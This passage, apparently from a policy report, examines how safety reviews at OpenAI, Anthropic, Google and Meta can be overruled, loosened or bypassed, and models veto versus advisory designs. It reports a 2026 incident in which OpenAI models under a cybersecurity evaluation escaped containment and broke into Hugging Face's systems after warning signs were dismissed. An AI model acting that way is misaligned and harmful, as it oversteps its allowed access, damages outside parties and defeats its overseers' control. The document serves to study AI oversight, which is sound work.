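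When the report comes out, it may not clarify much about the committee. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include every occasion on which the committee had delayed a release or required safeguards, and to describe the committee's staff and budget. But the memorandum requires only evidence of progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could fill a long report with grants and medical research. California can also get information privately, because senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, but the memorandum sets no such requirement for the Safety and Security Committee.

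In November 2026, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It quotes a warning about loss of control, which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The words match the statement that Christiano, a committee member, made on joining the board, so the state is using his assessment against the foundation he helps govern.

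### Anthropic's trust chooses directors

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study of the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lévesque (2026) observed that all the leading developers claim to work for the benefit of humanity. Such a mission may influence directors, but it does not specify who can stop a release.

Anthropic's best-known safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in September 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, increasing over time to a majority of the board. It chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 for a government job.

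The power to appoint directors is a slow way to delay a release. Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release the model in the biological weapons example. They could call the chief executive and object, but to force a delay they would have to rely on the board to instruct the chief executive. If the directors refused, the trustees might have to replace some of them, and the model would probably be on sale long before the new directors met.

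The trustees' power to choose directors can still affect releases that the trustees never discuss. A chief executive who knows that independent trustees choose most of the board has a reason to avoid launches that those directors would find reckless. The trustees also don't need to understand each model to choose careful directors. But this influence depends on the directors' judgement after appointment, and a well-intentioned director can come to see the business much as its managers do.

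Anthropic's stockholders could also weaken the trust. The company set it up with a provision that lets a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed. If enough investors lost patience with cautious directors, they could also use the provision to remove the trust's power to elect more of them.

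The trust's direct role in releases is mostly to receive Risk Reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board approved amendments to the policy "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees could comment on them but not block them.

The trust comes closest to being able to stop a release when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks from other developers' models, because the trustees must then approve the report too. But the report may cover several models, some already on the market, and the policy does not state what happens to those models if the trustees refuse to approve it.

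Anthropic's board has more authority than the trust in an ordinary dispute, since its directors can instruct the chief executive, as any company's board can. Anthropic has not published a rule requiring a launch to wait for the board or allowing a named committee of directors to halt one. OpenAI's foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its committee can intervene in a particular release.

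| Body | Power over a particular release | Power to choose directors | Information and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt the release | None of its own | Briefings on major releases; its chair can attend the company's board meetings |
| OpenAI Foundation's full board | Shared authority to delay, under the 2024 announcement | Appoints and can remove all the company's directors | Periodic safety briefings |
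| Anthropic's board | General authority over management; must approve certain Risk Reports | Not its main source of power over releases | Receives Risk Reports and internal feedback |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve certain Risk Reports | Elects some directors, rising to a majority | Receives Risk Reports and internal feedback |

### No published equivalent at Google or Meta

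Neither Google nor Meta appears to have given a board committee a stated power to delay an AI model's release. The governance body that reviews safety cases at Google DeepMind and the leadership team that approves releases at Meta are both internal. The directors of both companies could intervene under their general authority, as they could with any product.

Directors at Alphabet or Meta who blocked a launch would be in a weaker position than Kolter at OpenAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the votes there. A Meta director who blocked a launch against Zuckerberg's wishes could lose the seat at the next election, whereas OpenAI's chief executive has no such control over who sits on the foundation's board.

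Meta gave its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content moderation, the power to order it to restore or remove individual posts. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, and its binding power does not cover whether Meta releases an AI model.

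## How leaders overrule, avoid or rewrite a safety review

A reviewer can object to a launch and still fail to stop it. The chief executive may reject the objection, or the company may loosen the rule behind it. Someone may release the model without waiting for the review, or other staff may settle the matter before the reviewers hear about it. Most of the public examples come from OpenAI because a lawsuit and a serious security incident have exposed its decisions, so they do not show that OpenAI treats its reviewers worse than its rivals do.

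### Rejecting the recommendation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows an override, since the chief executive or a designate "can approve or reject" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Microsoft's and Meta's 2025 frameworks also left the final decision to executives. Anthropic's policy does not specify whether the chief executive can override the Responsible Scaling Officer.

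OpenAI requires more documentation from its safety reviewers than from the person who overrules them. The company must document the reviewers' decision and reasoning, but the appendix on decision-making does not require the chief executive to record a reason for rejecting their advice. The Frontier Governance Framework requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, but that justification does not have to address the reviewers' advice.

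Neither framework requires the chief executive to tell the board about an override. The board's Safety and Security Committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can demand reports and information, but it has to know what to ask for. Directors briefed on process might learn that the advisory group had reviewed a dozen models, but not that the chief executive had rejected its advice on one. The committee could fix this with a standing request for every rejected recommendation. At Anthropic, the directors automatically receive the decision and the internal feedback. The OCC's examiners expected a bank's risk managers to take their disagreements to the board themselves, but OpenAI's framework does not give its advisory group the right to do so.

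Once the board learns of an override, it can reverse the decision or order a different course. This works reasonably well for a model that customers use through OpenAI's servers, because the company can switch it off, but it would be almost useless for a model whose weights OpenAI had already published.

### Loosening the rule after a rival's release

A company can avoid overruling a reviewer by changing the standard the reviewer applies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The corresponding clause in the framework itself covers rival models at either the High or Critical capability level.

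OpenAI must meet four conditions before it lowers its safeguards:

- It rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards.
- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

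OpenAI's reason for allowing weaker safeguards is that a rival's poorly protected model raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. OpenAI might lower its requirement to 60, arguing that nearly everyone it then let through could have used the rival's model anyway.

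This argument depends on attackers knowing about the rival's model and being able to use it. It also weakens if the rival later improves its safeguards. The clause does not provide for restoring the old requirement in that case, though OpenAI promises more generally to reassess its safeguards when new evidence appears. Several developers could also each conclude that their own change added only a little risk, even if the changes together added a lot.

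*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that critics saw the clause as an invitation to compete by cutting safety. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought it foreshadowed a race to the bottom. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, said this race was already speeding up.

OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival to prevent such a race, and it does rule out the worst version, in which two companies keep weakening their safeguards below each other's. But OpenAI's minimum still depends on what another company does. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company with a dangerous model would determine the minimum for all of them.

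For a reviewer, this resembles Lehman's habit of raising its risk limits. If OpenAI lowered the requirement, the tester's evidence about the biological weapons model would be just as strong, but it might no longer show that the safeguards fell short. The chief executive could then launch the model without rejecting anyone's advice. The clause does not assign the decision to adjust the requirement to anyone. Under the framework's ordinary procedure, the advisory group would make a recommendation and the chief executive would decide.

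OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which has no clause allowing it to loosen safeguards in response to a rival's release. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under the document that does have such a clause, it would still have to judge the remaining risk acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework. But it would first have to define "acceptable", and a rival's behaviour could easily influence that definition.

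### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI can use the rival-release clause only under certain conditions, but it can also rewrite the whole Preparedness Framework through the same procedure it uses for a launch, in which the chief executive makes the final decision.

The April 2025 rewrite changed what reviewers could object to. According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Under the new text, it can release a High-capability model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI made part of the change because it had come to see a flaw in how it measured safeguards, which was to repeat its capability tests on the protected model. It now assesses each safeguard separately, which may well be more accurate. But reviewers now have to persuade the chief executive that the safeguards are not good enough, whereas before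 they could point to a rating above the limit.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad overall that the company had updated its framework, but he objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its commitments.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a gap that became important in 2026. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 text contained no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

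According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI ended the hold on its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed Astra's Critical rating four days later. It had still not updated the framework by then. The campaign complained that OpenAI was improvising protections, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, instead of following a standard written in advance.

This sequence does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule. The framework requires the company to specify safeguards but not to include them in the framework, and OpenAI set out safeguards for Critical capabilities in the announcement that confirmed Astra's rating. OpenAI had also expected to make the update but had not promised to. Still, a member of the advisory group who wanted development to stay halted in late August would have had no published Critical standard to cite, and the company could decide what would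 satisfy the rule when it most wanted to resume work.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework makes changes to its rules more visible. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight", which may not require their approval. OpenAI must publish the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could therefore launch a model under changed rules before publishing the change.

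### Launching without the review

The best-documented bypass of a safety review at a frontier developer took place in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it.

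Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the incident to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself presented a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people reliably followed its safety processes.

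Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness against OpenAI. But when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she gave the "speculative opinion" that the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That answer makes it harder to dismiss her as simply hostile to OpenAI.

Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made a similar claim in a 2024 *New York Times* report, reprinted in the NZ Herald. He said colleagues had told him Microsoft lacked the board's approval. He also thought OpenAI's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

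Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that they had, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian outlet Madhyamam of a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026. In Madhyamam's account, Microsoft confirmed the use of the model but not the missing approval. Microsoft may have believed that a limited test did not count as a release, but it does not seem to have offered that or any other explanation.

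Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. If so, Microsoft ignored its partner's advice as well as skipping the joint review. In the same article, Madhyamam reported that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The advice may have come from staff who did not tell their superiors, or "leadership" may mean the board.

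The test gave the public access to the model without the review that the two companies had agreed on, and OpenAI's directors learned of it by accident. Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", and the bypass had no visible consequences for anyone.

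Even a binding veto inside OpenAI might not have prevented this, because Microsoft launched the model. To enforce a veto over a partner, a developer needs a contract that provides for it or control over the model itself. OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4 until the joint board approved it, if its agreement with Microsoft allowed that.

A leader can also bypass a review by telling others that it has already happened or that the rules do not require it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one.

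At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo asked an expert witness, the former law school dean David Schizer, to assume this was true, though it had not been established. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. His reason was the same as Campbell's. If a company excuses a bypass whenever the model proves harmless, its staff will learn that they can skip the review whenever they feel confident, and they are likely to feel confident about most models.

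### The testing that continued before the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff made an important safety decision that, as far as the public record shows, never reached the safety reviewers. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an ongoing cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". After a server failed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on the 7th. The models then broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Not For Private Gain reconstructed this sequence largely from details that OpenAI released afterwards.

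The responders therefore made the judgement on 27 June. No published account shows that the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive considered the question. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee about earlier failures to contain the models, or whether the committee had any say in the decision to carry on.

No reviewer is known to have objected, so this was not an override. It may not have been a bypass either, because OpenAI's rules did not clearly require a review. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers deployments. It also lets the company review a model during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk, but OpenAI had underestimated what this model could do.

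The Frontier Governance Framework deals with incidents separately, through an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, staff assess whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI's public description names neither the advisory group nor the board committee among those teams.

OpenAI did have a faster route to the reviewers. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, the company can ask the Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. But somebody has to recognise the danger first, and the responders on 27 June apparently did not.

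The responders' judgement may have been more reasonable than it looks now. They did not know what would follow, and a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to make a model try to hack things, so suspicious activity is a weaker warning there than elsewhere. Not For Private Gain, however, considers the breach foreseeable and avoidable. It quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that the company had grown used to warning signs. Like the JPMorgan reviewers who approved the London Whale's model, the responders could have recommended a stop but saw no need for one.

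An automatic rule might have led to a different decision. For example, the company could pause any evaluation in which a model shows unexplained activity, and restart it only when someone outside the testing team agrees. Frequent false alarms would disrupt testing, but the team could no longer quietly decide to continue on its own.

OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Constantin reported that OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as one called Sol, and that the system has covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August. Staff no longer have to judge one of these models dangerous before monitoring it, but they still have to decide how to respond to an alert. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents before a training run continues would force a more deliberate decision. It might not cover an evaluation like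 the one in June, because it concerns training runs.

Leaders can also avoid a review less visibly, by classifying a model as one that doesn't need it. Goldman and Kahn noted that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The advisory group may still have reviewed it, since the lack of a public report doesn't prove that no review took place. But the Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and someone has to test an update to find such an increase, which the framework may not require.

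### What an outsider could detect

| What happened | Record it leaves | How an outsider might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive rejected a recommendation | The group's advice and reasons; possibly no written reply | An employee's account, court testimony or a regulator's request |
| The company loosened or rewrote a rule | A public acknowledgement or a new version of the framework | Comparing versions, and checking claims about a rival's safeguards |
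| Someone launched without the required review | A missing approval, or one dated after the launch | Comparing the date of first use with the date of approval |
| Other staff settled the question | Incident logs and internal messages | Usually an investigation after something goes wrong |

Rewriting the rules is easier to detect than overruling or avoiding a review, because OpenAI publishes its frameworks. An outsider can compare the 2025 text with its replacement and see which grounds for objecting were removed. It is harder to tell whether the company changed a rule because the rule was bad or because a particular model was about to break it. The dates help a little, since a change made a week before a launch deserves more suspicion than one made a year before.

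A bypass can stay hidden for years if the model does no obvious harm. Microsoft ran its test in India in 2022, the *New York Times* reported Kokotajlo's claim in 2024, and Microsoft's confirmation became public only in 2026. The decision to continue testing in June 2026 became public within about three months, largely because the breach had an outside victim. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police, before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

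An override may be the hardest of these to detect, because the objection and the decision both stay inside the company and nobody has a reason to ask about them if the launch appears successful. A developer could make overrides and bypasses much easier to detect by publishing, for each model, when the reviewers received the test results, when they made their recommendation, whether the decision-maker followed it, and when anyone outside the company first used the model. Publishing this information would not reveal how to build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

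The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 might be able to check such a record. OpenAI's published protocols for them cover how they talk with employees, resolve disputes and publish findings. They could compare the advisory group's recommendations with what the company then released, if OpenAI lets them see the recommendations.

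## How veto, hold and advice change which models are released

Reviewers sometimes object to models that are safe, so overriding them can be the right decision. A veto prevents leaders from overriding any objection, whether it is sound or mistaken. A short calculation can show when this does more good than harm.

### A model with four error rates

Suppose every AI model is either safe or unsafe to release. Reviewers miss an unsafe model with probability m and wrongly object to a safe one with probability f. Leaders override a correct objection with probability u and a mistaken one with probability v.

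A company releases an unsafe model if its reviewers miss the danger or its leaders override their objection. If reviewers miss a fraction m of unsafe models and leaders override a fraction u of the objections to the rest, the company releases a fraction m + (1 − m)u of its unsafe models. It holds back a safe model only if reviewers object and leaders let the objection stand. If reviewers object to a fraction f of safe models and leaders override a fraction v of those objections, the company holds back a fraction f(1 − v) of its safe models. Both u and v are 0 under a binding veto and 1 when leaders always ignore the reviewers' advice.

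A hypothetical company builds 100 models, 5 of them unsafe. Its reviewers miss a fifth of the unsafe models (m = 0.2) and object to a tenth of the safe ones (f = 0.1). On average, they make 13.5 objections, 4 correct and 9.5 mistaken.

| Who decides | u | v | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers with a veto | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Well-informed leaders | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.85 |
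| Leaders who override half of all objections at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Leaders who ignore all objections | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Compared with letting well-informed leaders override reviewers, the veto prevents 0.4 more unsafe releases and causes 6.65 more needless delays. The veto is therefore better only if one unsafe release does more harm than about 17 needless delays. If leaders override at random, the veto is better if an unsafe release does more harm than about 2.4 needless delays.

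The figure is also 2.4 for leaders who ignore every objection. With these error rates, the break-even point is always 2.375 times v/u, so it depends on how well leaders choose which objections to override, not on how many they override. A chief executive who overrides rarely but at random does no better per override than one who always overrides.

The break-even point also depends on the share of unsafe models. If 20 of the 100 models were unsafe, the break-even point against well-informed leaders would fall from 17 delays to 3.5. If only one were unsafe, it would rise to about 87. A company may therefore come to need a veto as its models become more dangerous.

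Suppose a needless delay costs $50 million, so that 17 of them cost roughly $830 million, and one unsafe release in ten ends in disaster. If the disaster costs $1 billion, about the smallest loss that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts as severe, an unsafe release costs $100 million on average, and the company should leave the decision to well-informed leaders. If the disaster costs $200 billion, the average is $20 billion, and a veto is much the better choice. People may disagree about vetoes because they are thinking of accidents of different sizes.

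The calculation leaves out cases where leaders hold back a model that the reviewers passed, and it treats all delays as equal. More seriously, it assumes that m and f stay the same whoever decides, though reviewers and developers know the rule and can change their behavior because of it.

### How candidly reviewers speak

Reviewers who can only advise need the chief executive to believe them, which is harder if the chief executive knows that they are more cautious. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a decision-maker with different aims. In equilibrium, the sender reports only the broad range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the reports become more informative as the two sides' aims get closer.

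An invented example shows why exact reports fail. A reviewer knows a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants safeguards that match the risk, and the reviewer always wants 10 points more. If the chief executive believed exact numbers, the reviewer would report a risk of 50 as 60. The chief executive would learn to subtract 10, the reviewer would then add 20, and soon the chief executive could no longer work out the risk from the reports.

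The chief executive can still believe two broad reports. After "below 30" the chief executive sets the safeguards at 15, and after "above 30" at 65. When the risk is exactly 30, the reviewer wants 40, which is equally far from both, so the reviewer has no reason to lie whether the risk is above or below 30. If the reviewer wanted only 5 points more than the chief executive, the reviewer could credibly report three ranges. If the difference were 25 points, the chief executive could not believe any report.

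Relying on such vague advice can be worse than letting the cautious reviewer decide. In the example, the chief executive misses the right level by 14.5 points on average, while the reviewer would miss it by 10. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker does better to hand over a decision than to ask for advice if the other person is better informed and the gap between their aims is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. This favours a veto for reviewers who know much more than the chief executive and are only slightly more cautious.

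The result is weaker when the only choice is whether to launch. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied a decision-maker who accepts or rejects a project after hearing from a biased expert. A decision-maker with no information of their own follows every recommendation if the bias is small, so advice and delegation lead to the same decisions. When the decision-maker does have their own information, advice works better than delegation. The expert in the paper leans towards acceptance, as a product manager might, but the reasoning should also hold for one who leans towards refusal. A chief executive who can properly check an objection therefore has a good reason to keep the decision.

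People are also more honest than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers chose among three projects, but only the worker knew which was best. They wanted the same project in three of the four possible situations and opposite ones in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it when their interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision and relied on what workers told them. Similarly, a chief executive could get sound advice on a dozen uncontroversial launches but slanted advice on one that divides the company.

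### How hard reviewers look

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A chief executive with no time to study a model will usually approve whatever a trusted reviewer recommends. The reviewer then has real authority, and u and v are both close to 0 even without a veto. Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards subordinates, but at an AI developer the subordinate whom a hurried chief executive trusts may be the head of product rather than a safety reviewer.

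Real authority is hard to measure from outside a company. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates, but warned that people censor themselves when they expect to be overruled. If a chief executive never overrules the safety reviewers, the executive may respect their judgment, or the reviewers may have given up objecting.

Aghion and Tirole's main result is about the effort a boss and a subordinate each put into finding the best project. In their model, if the boss has formal authority, the subordinate benefits from learning which project is best only when the boss has not found out independently. If the boss finds out half the time, the subordinate's expected gain from learning the answer is half of what the best project is worth to them.

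If the subordinate decides instead, one who knows the answer always gets the full value. One who doesn't know follows the boss's suggestion when there is one, which we assume gives them 40% of the value. The boss has a suggestion half the time, so a subordinate who doesn't know the answer gets 20% on average, and learning it adds the other 80%. People search harder when nobody can overrule them, so a veto should lead reviewers to miss fewer unsafe models.

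In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe an exception. The right to decide may make a subordinate search less if they have an option that suits them without any investigation but harms the boss. A reviewer with a veto has such an option, because they can refuse every doubtful model without running another test. They would then miss fewer unsafe models but refuse many more safe ones. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out the option or letting the boss veto it in certain circumstances. A developer could require every refusal to cite a test that other people can repeat.

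Reviewers also choose what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) found that advice can work better than delegation when experts decide what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns only what matters to them, but an adviser knows the decision-maker will discount one-sided advice, so they may look for facts useful to both. A reviewer who has to persuade the chief executive might therefore spend a week finding a fix that saves the launch date, but would have less reason to if they held a veto.

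### What developers disclose

Reviewers get much of their information from the engineers who built the model, and a veto gives those engineers a reason to withhold it. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates tell a boss with formal authority less when their aims are far from the boss's, though they may tell the boss more when their aims are close. An engineer might mention an odd test result if it would only start a discussion, but might dismiss it as noise if they expect it to stop the launch. Reviewers can limit this problem by getting the full test logs and access to the model.

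Even a modest loss of information can cancel the safety benefit of a veto. If the invented company's reviewers missed 28% of unsafe models under a veto, up from 20%, the company would release 1.4 unsafe models. Well-informed leaders with better-informed reviewers would release the same number of unsafe models and hold back less than a third as many safe ones.

A veto can also improve the models that reach the reviewers, though economists disagree about how often this happens. Dessein concluded that a decision-maker usually does better by delegating fully to a better-informed person than by keeping a veto over that person's proposals, unless their aims conflict severely. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) strengthened this result. But *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) showed that a veto can be better than delegation, however small the conflict,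 if it deters people from submitting poor proposals. If the threat of refusal led the company's engineers to repair two of the five unsafe models before review, a veto would allow the release of only 0.6 unsafe models.

Some product teams may want the widest possible launch regardless of the test results. Hu and Lei (2022) analysed this kind of proposer in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* and found that the best rule uses a veto, provided the decision-maker is more risk-averse than the proposer. In their example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, an aggressive one or neither. Each policy suits one of two equally likely situations, and only an adviser knows which situation is real. A suitable policy is worth 1 to the policy maker and an unsuitable one is worth −3, so without the adviser's information the policy maker does best to adopt neither. The adviser always values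 the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and inaction at 0.

The policy maker can get the adviser to tell the truth by approving every mild proposal and rejecting half the aggressive ones at random. The adviser then expects to gain 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie, and the policy maker gains 0.75 on average. No developer should reject safe models at random, but a product team has more reason to be honest if an ambitious launch is more likely to fail review than a cautious one.

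### The case for letting executives decide

A chief executive who makes the release decision has to answer for both the harm a launch causes and the consequences of a delay. Under a veto, executives can blame the reviewers for a late launch, and also for approving a model that turns out to be dangerous. Some theory also favours a single decision-maker. In *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, Dessein found that a leader's decisions are often better than majority votes, because a leader's authority reduces self-serving discussion.

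Accountability works only if outsiders can find out who decided and what warnings they had, and it does not undo harm already done. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a named person be responsible for every consequential decision about a frontier system. That person could equally be a reviewer or a chief executive.

Executives also hear from customers, security staff and governments, so they may know things that the reviewers do not. This knowledge helps if it shows that an objection is mistaken, because it raises v without raising u. For example, the chief executive may know that engineers blocked the tester's attack that morning. But knowing that a rival will launch on Wednesday only makes a delay more expensive. It doesn't help to tell a correct objection from a mistaken one, so leaders who act on it will override both kinds more often.

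Perhaps the most serious objection to a veto is that people blame reviewers for approving a model that harms someone, but seldom notice when reviewers delay a safe one by two months. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing sick patients. Suppose fear of blame led the invented company's reviewers to miss only 10% of unsafe models but object to 30% of safe ones. A veto would then release 0.5 unsafe models and hold 28.5 safe ones, while well-informed leaders would release 0.95 and hold 8.55. The break-even point would rise from 17 delays to 44.

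Executives have the opposite problem, since investors quickly notice a late product. A company can also reduce the reviewers' fear by judging a decision on the evidence and warnings available at the time, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, rather than on how it turned out. This would protect a reviewer who approved a model for good reasons. It is harder to hold reviewers to account for needless refusals, because nobody can observe whether an unreleased model would have been safe in use.

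### The case for a veto

Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest on the most valuable models, which may also be the most dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. A summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), adds that staff accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. Employees who trust their managers have less reason to talk to a journalist, so the accusation may not represent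 the whole staff.

If pressure led well-informed leaders to override 40% of correct objections instead of 10%, the invented company would release 2.6 unsafe models. The veto would then be better if an unsafe release did more harm than about four delays.

Reviewers also feel commercial pressure. They work for the same company and may own its shares. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the London Whale's model under such pressure. A veto may move the pressure from the chief executive to the reviewer, where it is harder to see. A veto also doesn't bind competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

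Irreversible harm, for example from published weights, is a stronger argument for a binding veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if someone can step in beforehand. Their example is a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and "one no is enough" to stop the launch.

A reviewer's veto can last for years, whereas a rocket that misses its launch can often fly a few days later. Giving every reviewer a veto also blocks more safe models. If ten reviewers could each block a release, and each independently objected to 10% of safe models, they would block about 65% of them. A refusal can also do lasting harm, for instance if the blocked model would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did.

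The case for a veto is strongest when a release cannot be undone and delaying it does little harm, as with publishing the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon. It is weakest for a limited release to vetted customers, which the company can end within minutes.

### Designs between advice and a veto

Requiring the company to give written reasons for overriding an objection is probably the easiest way to improve on plain advice. A convincing answer is easier to write when the objection is mistaken than when it is correct, so the requirement should reduce overrides of correct objections (u) more than overrides of mistaken ones (v). If it halved u to 0.05 and left v at 0.7, the hypothetical company would release 1.2 unsafe models instead of 1.4 and hold back the same number of safe ones.

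Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes an American nuclear safety board whose advice the Energy Department must answer but need not accept. For a government project to build human-level AI, Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board of technical experts with binding authority over steps such as training a new model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, require companies to explain why they are going ahead with a release.

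Written reasons can become a formality. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of companies that log a challenge only after the decision, too late to affect it. Dessein's work on leaders suggests having someone other than the decision-maker run the discussion so that everyone has a "right to voice". Hastings-Woodhouse would let a technical employee dissent anonymously through a representative, and would require the project to resolve the concern rather than just record it.

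Two-person approval requires both a reviewer and an executive to approve a release, as Anthropic's policy may do. If 5 of 100 models were unsafe, and each person independently missed 20% of unsafe models and objected to 10% of safe ones, the company would on average release 0.2 unsafe models and hold back about 18 safe ones. In practice, both people may miss the same unsafe models because they read the same test report.

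Reviewers who must both approve a release may take less care. Garfagnini and colleagues found that people who must agree can each be less cautious, because one person's approval matters only if the other approves too. If both reviewers came to miss 40% of unsafe models, 0.8 unsafe models would be released, which is not much better than with one careful reviewer who has a veto. In Garfagnini and colleagues' model, the unbiased decision-maker does better to hear the other person's advice and then decide alone.

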